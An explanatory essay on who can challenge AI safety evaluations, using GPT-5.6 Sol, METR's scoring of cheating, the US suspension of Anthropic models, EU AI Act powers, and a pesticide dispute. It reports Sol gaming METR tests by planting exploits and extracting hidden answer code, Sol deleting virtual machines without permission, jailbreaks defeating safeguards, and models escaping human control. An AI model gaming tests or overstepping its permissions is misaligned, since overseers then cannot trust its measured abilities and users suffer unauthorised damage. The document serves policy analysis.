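# Who can challenge expert safety evaluations of AI systems, and how the disputes are settled

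## What a safety evaluation claims and where it can be challenged

A safety evaluation tests or reviews what an AI system can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing, to support a judgement about its risk. Developers evaluate their own models. Nonprofit groups, specialist firms and government institutes also run evaluations, often with access that the developer grants. Researchers typically put questions or staged scenarios to the system and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The results then help someone decide whether to release the system, delay it or add safeguards.

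A challenger is any person or body that disputes a safety evaluation or the decision based on it, such as an employee who saw the tests, a researcher with different results, a union whose members have to work with the system, or a state. The judgment that a system is "safe enough" combines several claims of different kinds, and evidence that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model whose safety report OpenAI published on 9 July 2026, is a useful example, though it is no longer OpenAI's strongest model. The public record covers the whole path from test scores to release and includes a measurement that the people who took it did not trust.

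### From a test to a decision

OpenAI judges its models against its Preparedness Framework. This is a safety framework, a developer's published rules for which capability levels require which safeguards. A threshold is a capability or risk level, set by such a framework or by a law, that triggers extra duties when a system reaches it. The Preparedness Framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates Sol High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement.

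The biology rating starts from test results. One test has 350 questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong, and the model earns credit for a question only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set an "indicative threshold" of 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Sol scored 55.5%. A challenger can dispute the score itself by asking whether the model had seen the questions in training, whether the scoring worked, and whether the testers drew out the model's best performance. OpenAI dropped an older self-improvement test after a review found that it included problems nobody could have solved under the test conditions. Such faults are easiest to catch for people who can see the transcripts and test files, usually the developer's own staff and a few outside evaluators.

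Sol beat the indicative threshold on three of four biology tests, so OpenAI treats it as able to give novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. This inference depends on the hypothesis that a novice's main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill, and that written answers about failed experiments are a fair stand-in for that skill. OpenAI acknowledges that laboratory studies may change the conclusion. A working virologist could have good reasons to doubt the hypothesis without disputing the scores. Alex Mallen of the research nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR how hard it is to make test results meaningful outside the test setting. Results can understate or overstate what a model can do. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound, since better prompting or longer runs might draw more out of a model, whereas Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from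 usage data inside OpenAI and Google that models manage much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks imply.

An evaluation also assumes certain conditions of use, the circumstances in which people will use a product. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Sol on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, and the model completed it in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small business networks with weak security if it already had access and had been told to attack. It added that real networks are larger and more complicated. AISI doesn't know whether a particular hospital's network resembles the simulation, but the hospital's administrators do. The conditions of use also include safeguards. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* points out that AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra,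 a newer OpenAI model, without the public release's guardrails against cyberattacks.

OpenAI's advice that users should supervise Sol during long coding jobs rests on a less visible assumption, that users will actually do so. The risk is real, since monitoring of OpenAI's internal use had found a case in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines and Sol, unable to find them, cleared out three others without asking. The advice is sensible, but only the programmers can say whether anyone watches the screen for six hours. Farm workers in Britain once disputed the same kind of assumption with a government pesticides committee.

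Finally, somebody has to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable. AISI also attacked Sol's safeguards, and in every round it found universal jackbreaks in the cyber domain, often within hours. Universal jailbreaks are techniques that defeat the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made its recommendation, and the company determined that the safeguards were sufficient for general release.

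Someone could accept all of those findings and still oppose the release. OpenAI argued that severe harm takes a long chain of successful steps, with barriers at each, and that broad access currently helps defenders more than attackers. The argument about the chain is technical, and a security researcher could test it. But skill at testing models gives nobody special authority to weigh the defenders' gain against the losses of those who are attacked, and the people who would bear those losses have at least as good a claim to an opinion.

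### Three numbers for one model

The remaining area in OpenAI's framework is self-improvement, the danger that a model could take over much of the work of building better models. METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, examined Sol for this before release. Its best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) define in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR estimates it by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and comparing those times with the model's success rate on the same tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need far less time.

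METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had run on the same set-up. It defines cheating to include exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to expose a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated Sol's time horizon under three scoring rules.

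| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR did not call any of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds when you're barefoot and over 3,000 when you're wearing boots.

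The 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures come from the same runs of the same model on the same tasks, so the gap between them, a factor of about 24, comes from the scoring rule rather than sampling error. A model that copies the answer from hidden source code has not done the work the task represents, so crediting it with a long task overstates its ability. Marking the attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, which nobody observed. Discarding the attempts avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years of full-time work.

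METR could shrink that interval by writing more long tasks, repeating the runs and closing the loopholes. It also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might yield more honest attempts to count. If Sol never cheated, the three rules would give the same number. METR's November 2026 update did some of this by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A drawback of new tasks is that they also change the estimates for old models. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its figure for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and its figures for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

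How a cheating attempt should be scored depends on what the estimate is for, so further runs can't settle it. A firm that wants software written cares what the model does within the rules, while someone worried about humans losing control of a system has reason to count a successful break-in as a capability. METR's standard rule produces the lowest of the three figures, which makes it a strict grade of the model's work but a lenient measure of its danger.

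OpenAI faced a similar choice in a biology test where models sometimes refuse to answer, and there it chose caution. It reports both the raw score and what the score would be if every refusal had been a correct answer. For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, this adjustment raised the result from 65% to 83.8%, above the indicative threshold of 80%.

METR did reach a conclusion about Sol. It believed that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet the Critical threshold for self-improvement. Its grounds were other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. A challenger who demolished all three time-horizon figures would therefore leave METR's conclusion roughly where it was, and would do better to examine the scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI's own rating is also the bolder claim, since it places Sol below High, and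 METR's conclusion concerned only Critical. (OpenAI has since released a model that it does rate High for self-improvement, GPT-6.2 Astra, as thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports.)

When a safety threshold is loosely worded, people can disagree about whether it has been crossed even if their measurements nearly match. Anthropic had reported that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, using the company's internal data, put the figure at 1.9 in November 2026 and explained the difference by its inclusion of models that Anthropic had not yet released. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who then wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

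### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Chemical regulators faced this mixture of measurement and choice in the 1970s. American agencies were getting widely different risk estimates from the same studies because they used different statistical assumptions and methods of extrapolation. Both industry and public interest groups sued. Congress and the Food and Drug Administration directed the National Academy of Sciences to take up the problem, and in 1983 its National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, known in the field as the Red Book. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* retells this history and discusses what AI policy could learn from it.

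The committee distinguished risk assessment, the estimate of how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk management, the decision about which risk to accept and what to do about it. It divided assessment into four stages. Scientists establish whether a substance can cause harm (hazard identification), how the harm varies with the amount (dose-response), and how much of the substance people encounter (exposure assessment), then combine these into an overall estimate (risk characterization). The committee feared that if assessment and management merged, officials would bend assessments to suit a policy they had already chosen, and policy choices would be mistaken for scientific findings.

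Critics object that choices about caution get into the assessment anyway, mostly at the dose-response stage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dose of 100 units gives tumours to an extra 10% of rats, and that people take in 0.01 units. No study is large enough to observe the effect at so low a dose, so assessors have to assume a curve relating dose to risk. If risk falls in proportion to dose, the human risk is 0.1 × (0.01 / 100), or one in 100,000, which means 500 cases among 50 million people. If doses below one unit do nothing, there are no cases, and the rat data fit both assumptions. The committee knew about this difficulty and wanted agencies to make such assumptions explicit.

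Whoever sets the default assumption can therefore settle much of the outcome without appearing to make a political decision. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider the proportional model for radiation, as part of a drive to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. According to *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, the order cited no supporting evidence. On the other side of the debate, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader had distrusted risk quantification altogether, because he thought ever finer estimates could become a standing excuse to delay action on harms that were already obvious to the people suffering them.

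METR's rule for cheating and OpenAI's indicative thresholds are both defaults of this kind. In one protein-design test, OpenAI set the threshold at 30%, based on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement. Setting a threshold is formally part of risk assessment, but the choice depends partly on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous model. The Red Book's distinction between risk assessment and risk management is therefore imperfect, but it is still worth keeping because it requires an evaluator to state which assumptions came from evidence and a developer to state how much risk it has decided to accept. A challenger can then dispute either statement.

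### Having a point and having a hearing

No one is obliged to listen to a challenger just because she knows something the evaluator missed. Legal standing is the right to have a court or tribunal hear a challenge. A claim to be heard is a reason why a challenger's view should count, based on what she knows or how she is affected, whether or not the law recognizes it. The hospital administrator who knows that her network is weaker than AISI's simulation has a strong claim to be heard about the conditions of use, but may have no legal standing anywhere. A company with a financial stake in the decision might have standing but know nothing about the tests.

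Once a challenge reaches court, the outcome depends a lot on the standard of review, which sets how closely a court or appeal board re-examines an expert decision. A reviewing body that defers to an expert accepts the expert's judgement unless it is clearly unreasonable or badly explained. A judge has reasonable grounds for deferring to OpenAI's virologists on what a troubleshooting score means, but much weaker grounds for deferring to the company on how much danger other people should accept.

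## Who has the authority to judge an AI system safe

The company that built an AI model usually decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release, and few of these decisions reach a court. No law in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model, one that can do many different kinds of task. Other bodies test models or audit developers, and a government can sometimes restrict a model after its release.

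| Who judges | What it evaluates | Can it stop a release? | Who can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Capabilities, safeguards and the remaining risk | Yes | The developer's board |
| Outside assessors, such as METR | Whatever the developer gives them access to | No | The developer can release anyway |
| UK AI Security Institute | Capabilities and safeguards | No | The developer can release anyway |
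| US Commerce Department | Risks to national security | It has forced two models offline after release, using export controls | The department itself, a court or Congress |
| European Commission's AI Office | Compliance with the EU's AI Act, and large-scale risks | It can have a model restricted or recalled, but does not approve releases in advance | The EU's Court of Justice |

### Developers and their boards

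Under the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and proposed safeguards and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision. The framework classifies a model as Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

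In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named it OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity, and OpenAI began the rollout two days later. The rating did not prevent release, but it changed the terms. A High model needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. It also reserved the full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Because OpenAI already agreed that Astra was Critical, a challenger who wanted to stop it would have had to show that the safeguards were too weak.

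OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Staying within scope is not one of the framework's three areas, so a High or Critical rating alone would not explain the decision. The company used discretion that its published thresholds don't describe, and an outsider would struggle to predict when it will use it again.

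Anthropic also rates its own models. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, which Anthropic itself had written. Both statements can be true, since a model might help a skilled team a great deal and still fall short of the threshold.

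A developer can also change the rules. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and dropped the pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A serious argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, the most capable models will come from less careful ones. But the change makes it harder to hold Anthropic to its policy. A challenger who wants a pause now has to show that the safeguards are inadequate and that Anthropic is well ahead, and Anthropic judges both.

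The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is meant to divide power within the company developing the AI. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities that a developer must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give the people it assigns enough staff, money, computing power and information. An employee with doubts about a launch may then have someone to turn to other than the manager who owns the risk, although the developer still decides who holds each responsibility.

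### Assessors who can only advise

An outside assessor, such as METR, evaluates a developer's systems or safeguards without being part of the developer. The developer largely sets the terms of the assessor's access and can release a model whatever the assessor concludes. NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required third-party evaluations. The EU's AI Act recommends them for large developers but does not require them.

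The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, but it cannot block a model's release, as OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6 Sol showed. It can, however, publish its findings, which gives other challengers evidence they could not have gathered themselves.

### Compulsory and voluntary audits

By June 2026 the Illinois General Assembly had passed SB 315, which would require developers of the most advanced AI models to have a third party audit their safety practices. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) calls this the first such requirement in the country and says Governor JB Pritzker planned to sign the bill. California's SB 53 and New York's law rely on what companies report about themselves, whereas an Illinois auditor would check whether a company keeps its own safety commitments.

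Whether a company follows its own safety rules is a narrower question than whether its model is safe. An auditor could have found Anthropic fully compliant both before and after February 2026, even though the company dropped its most demanding promise that month. Such an audit is most useful to a challenger who suspects that a company isn't doing what it claims, and of little use to one who thinks the company's rules are too weak.

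As introduced in 2025, two California bills would set rules for those who check AI systems. SB 813 would let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer with a certificate would gain some protection in lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill would let an auditor block a release. Fathom, a nonprofit, has pushed for laws under which "independent verification organizations" check developers' work. The legal protection in SB 813 gives developers a reason to submit to a check that they could otherwise refuse. It could also leave an injured person worse off than if nobody had checked, because she would have to overcome the certificate in court.

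The federal government has preferred promises. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official replacement for "artificial intelligence", as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains.) The document is one page long. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) sets out its four layers:

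1. Internal controls track a model's behaviour during training and deployment, including whether it hacks or enters technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team verifies that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
3. A third-party auditor independently assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board reviews the audit reports and enforces repairs.

The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and President Trump called it "morally binding". According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim for their board committees to meet by the January date. Each company therefore hires its own auditor, and part of its own board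 decides what to do about the audit. None of the four layers Baker Botts lists involves publishing the audit.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the same administration forced two models offline. It already had a body that tests AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. On 2 June the president had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could give the government access to powerful models up to 30 days before release.

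Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its deployment.

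At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

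Lutnick said the reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, complained that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company understood from officials that someone had found a jailbreak. The source turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

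Anthropic argued that the technique gave attackers nothing new, though it did not deny that the technique worked. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same problems to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. The company added that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release a new model.

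If officials feared the particular code in Amazon's report, these tests nearly settle the question, because Haiku 4.5 can write it. But *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes the government's claim as broader, that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 the capabilities of Mythos. Tests on a handful of easy vulnerabilities can't show what the same technique would yield on hard ones. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed no capability unique to Mythos, and an independent tester with access to both models could have checked. The government published no evaluation that would let anyone else do so. On 18 June four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Commerce for its technical evaluations, its legal authority and its criteria for lifting the restrictions, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*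 (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

The release of GPT-5.6 Sol makes the government's treatment of Fable 5 harder to defend. AISI found universal jailbreaks in Sol, whereas according to Anthropic, nobody had found one in Fable 5 by 30 June. The White House asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners, but Sol then went on general release. The government could argue that safeguards matter more when the model they protect is more capable. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, so a flaw in Fable's safeguards could do more harm than the same flaw in Sol's.

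More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and the company's technical staff were meeting officials almost daily. Lutnick then restored access in two steps. On 26 June he exempted a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that the list had around 100 organisations. Mythos 5 returned first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because the government could choose who used it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

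By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique in Amazon's report. The classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for testing. It also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that accurately describes CAISI's view, it is hard to see which technical finding justified the suspension. Anthropic changed its safeguards and made these promises before the government lifted the controls, so lifting them doesn't show that the government had come to think its original decision was wrong.

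Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and that CAISI was responsible for assessing models (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler said a private letter of this kind needed no such review, and none took place. The Commerce Department alone therefore assessed the risk, decided it was unacceptable and later judged whether Anthropic had done enough. Kessler added that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in the June order, which puts pressure on them to comply with a voluntary scheme.

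The Commerce Department's authority to apply export controls to AI models is uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that using software remotely over the cloud is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the department's directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

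Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute, with a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### The European Commission's AI Office

The EU's AI Act comes closer to that description. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, including extra duties for the most capable models, which pose a "systemic risk" of large-scale harm. Amendments in July 2026 delayed the rules for most high-risk AI systems until December 2027, but the Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026.

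The Commission can demand documents and information from a developer under Article 91 of the Act, and can fine it for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

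The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and the Commission did not name its recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

The office also has a scientific panel of independent experts, which can formally warn it that a model looks dangerous. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules. The Commission chooses up to 60 experts through a public call, for renewable two-year terms. They must have relevant scientific, technical or social expertise, and they may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They also publish declarations of interest.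 If suitable candidates apply, each EU and European Economic Area country gets one to three members, and at least four-fifths of the panel must come from those countries. The Commission appointed a full panel of 60 in June 2026, and the members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

The Commission appoints the panel's members and assigns most of their tasks, but they can start work on a formal warning, called a qualified alert, on their own initiative. For an alert, Article 90 of the Act requires the panel to have reason to suspect either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model. The alert must describe the facts and the reasons for concern, and a simple majority of members, 31 of the 60, must support it. The Commission can then use its powers to investigate, but it doesn't have to, and the model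 stays on the market in the meantime.

The panel's hardest problem may be getting evidence. A member leading a task can ask the AI Office to obtain information from a developer if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supports the request. The office can refuse after considering whether the request is necessary and proportionate, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, only the lead member and the task's contributors, normally two, see the developer's answer. With two contributors, at least 28 of the 31 votes needed for an alert based on that answer would come from members who had not read it.

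Outsiders cannot trigger an alert, though they can use the AI Office's separate tools for complaints and whistleblowing. They can address the panel itself only at a public-interest hearing on a theme, which the chair can request if at least three members want one. The Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions.

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the panel's work up to late November 2026, mentions no alert. It says the panel helped write questions that the AI Office put to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which their models escaped human control. The office asked both companies to list every instance in which a model had breached containment, and to say whether the EU had been affected and what they had since changed in their risk assessments.

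## Farm workers against Britain's pesticides committee

The EU's scientific panel is too new to have much of a record of dealing with outsiders who think it has made a mistake. Britain's Advisory Committee on Pesticides, a group of experts appointed to give the government its official scientific opinion, has a longer one. From 1979 to 1983 it stood by its opinion of the weedkiller 2,4,5-T despite objections from the National Union of Agricultural and Allied Workers, which represented people who sprayed it.

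Foresters, farmers and councils used 2,4,5-T to clear unwanted plants, and American forces sprayed it in Vietnam as an ingredient of Agent Orange. Manufacturing it creates dioxins. *Environmental Regulation and the Doctrine of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wagner, 1986) describes one of them, TCDD, as among the most toxic substances known. The danger therefore depends on how much dioxin the manufacturer leaves in the product and how much of the spray gets onto people.

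### Three reviews and a dossier

In March 1979 the committee published a review of 2,4,5-T and concluded that the herbicide was safe. In November the union took its complaints to Peter Walker, the agriculture minister, who invited it to send the committee a paper and offered to arrange a meeting. In December he refused to hold an inquiry because he had seen no evidence to justify another review. According to Hansard (1979), the official record of Parliament, he said the products "can safely be used provided, as with all chemicals, they are used as recommended".

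The union's dossier, *Not a Minute Longer*, reached the ministry on 12 March 1980. It attributed illness and miscarriages in farm workers' families to the spray. The next day, MPs asked Jerry Wiggin, a junior agriculture minister, to suspend use of the spray while the committee studied the dossier (Hansard, 1980). He refused, and said he was "mystified by the rationality" of some unions' decision to stop using it.

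In December 1980 the committee published a second review and again found no reason for a ban. In May 1982 Coggon and Acheson published an article in *The Lancet* that, according to the Labour MP Dennis Skinner, linked 2,4,5-T to soft-tissue cancer. Walker told Parliament that he had asked the committee for its observations. Hansard contains no sign that he considered acting before he had them. The committee published its third review in January 1983. In June 1985 a minister was still answering questions about a ban by referring to the committee's work (Hansard, 1985).

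### What each side counted as evidence

Toxicologists made up most of the committee. They relied on laboratory tests and on epidemiology, which compares disease rates between people who have and haven't been exposed to a substance. The union had collected cases of illness from its members. It also knew how people sprayed in practice, which no laboratory study could show.

Brian Wynne, a British sociologist of science, analysed the dispute in 1989 and retold it in his and Scott Lash's introduction to Beck's *Risk Society* (1992). They wrote that the committee dismissed the dossier's medical cases as anecdotal and uncontrolled. As critics of the committee, they may have made its reasons seem weaker than they were. But a scientific committee advising the European Commission also examined the union's evidence and found it too flimsy to support a ban, according to *Scientists urge care with 2,4,5-T*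 (The Press, 1982).

Wynne's main criticism concerns the words "used as recommended". The committee's assurance held only if manufacturers kept dioxin out of the product and workers sprayed it under the correct conditions. A chemist can check the first condition by testing a sample, but the workers were the experts on the second, because it depends on what happens on farms. One farmers' representative called the official conditions "Cloud-cuckoo-land from behind the laboratory bench". Workers said the instructions were often illegible or lost, the right spraying equipment was often unavailable, protective clothing was often inadequate, and people under pressure to finish a job ignored the weather.

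So the committee could be right about the toxicology and still be wrong about the danger to workers. Lash and Wynne write that the committee added the condition about correct use only after it had rejected the dossier. But Walker had already stated it in December 1979, three months before the dossier arrived. The government had told the union that its case assumed correct use, and some of the union's members could say whether that assumption was true.

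The science was also less settled than ministers made it sound. Before the dossier arrived, Wiggin told Parliament that he knew of no evidence of foetal abnormalities in animals exposed to 2,4,5-T (Hansard). Wagner describes such evidence from the late 1960s, when an American laboratory gave the chemical to pregnant mice and rats and found more deformed offspring than expected. Manufacturers objected that the sample contained about 31 parts per million of dioxin, while Dow Chemical's product contained 0.1. The objection was fair, but a government institute repeated the test with much purer material and still found birth defects. Hercules, another manufacturer, disputed that result with its own study, but reviewers discovered that its scientists had misplaced a decimal point and given their rats a tenth of the institute's dose.

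### How much the conditions of use can matter

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2,4,5-T harms someone once in a million uses when people follow the recommendations, and once in 10,000 uses when they don't. Suppose also that 20% of uses depart from the recommendations. The average risk is then:

(0.8 × 1) + (0.2 × 100) = 20.8 per million uses

That average is about 21 times the official figure, and 96% of the harm comes from uses that depart from the recommendations, which the official figure leaves out. Better toxicology would hardly change the result. If new studies halved the estimated risk under recommended conditions, the average would fall only from 20.8 to 20.4. If half the people who depart from the recommendations followed them instead, it would fall to 10.9. Even if only 1% of uses departed from the recommendations, the average would be almost double the official figure.

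The result depends heavily on the assumption that a bad spraying is 100 times as dangerous as a good one. The USDA-States-EPA 2,4,5-T RPAR Assessment Team's *The Biologic and Economic Assessment of 2,4,5-T* (1979), a report by American federal and state experts, cites research in which gloves and a long-sleeved shirt cut skin exposure to 12.3% of what a worker in short sleeves and no gloves received. A worker without them gets about eight times as much. If harm rises in proportion to exposure, and a fifth of workers go without them, the average risk is about 2.4 times the official figure, a much smaller error than the invented numbers give.

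Workers can also be exposed when equipment fails. The team describes an Oregon worker whose hose broke and soaked his trousers and boots, which he wore for another four hours. On the same day a leaking valve had kept his hand wet for three hours. The team also reports a field study that estimated exposure from patches attached to workers' clothing. Twelve people with backpack sprayers absorbed between 0.0011 and 0.0300 milligrams of 2,4,5-T per kilogram of body weight per hour, about a 27-fold difference among people doing the same kind of job.

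The same calculation applies to OpenAI's advice that programmers should supervise GPT-5.6 Sol during long jobs. It is unknown how many of these jobs run unsupervised and how much worse those jobs go.

### The case for the committee

Miscarriages and most of the illnesses that people blamed on 2,4,5-T also happen where nobody sprays it. A union that asks its members for cases will collect some even if the chemical is harmless. Wagner contrasts these illnesses with the cancer caused by asbestos, which is so unusual that a diagnosis plus a history of exposure nearly proves the link. To blame 2,4,5-T for a miscarriage, a researcher needs to know how many women miscarried in similar places where it wasn't used, and a dossier of cases can't show that. The committee was right to treat the union's medical evidence as a reason to investigate and not as proof.

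The union's evidence about working conditions didn't prove harm either. A worker whose instruction sheet was lost may have absorbed more of the chemical than the committee assumed, but the larger amount was not necessarily dangerous. Regulators usually leave a margin for this. According to the American Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the usual limit for human exposure was a tenth of the level that caused birth defects in test animals. If a worker's exposure with gloves and long sleeves was exactly at that limit, working without them would raise it to about eight times the limit and use up most of the margin. A worker whose exposure started far below the limit would still be under it.

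The best argument for the committee is that safer working practices would protect workers better than a ban. Tom King, the minister for local government, told MPs in July 1980 that all pesticides are dangerous, even sodium chlorate, and that "the question is the method and extent of their use" (Hansard (1980)). If workers are harmed because they lack gloves and good equipment, banning one weedkiller would leave them just as exposed to its replacement, while training and inspection would protect them against all pesticides. The European scientific committee partly took this approach. It rejected the union's demand for a ban, but wanted to stop people spraying near wild fruit and mushrooms, and thought Britain could halve its limit on dioxin in the product.

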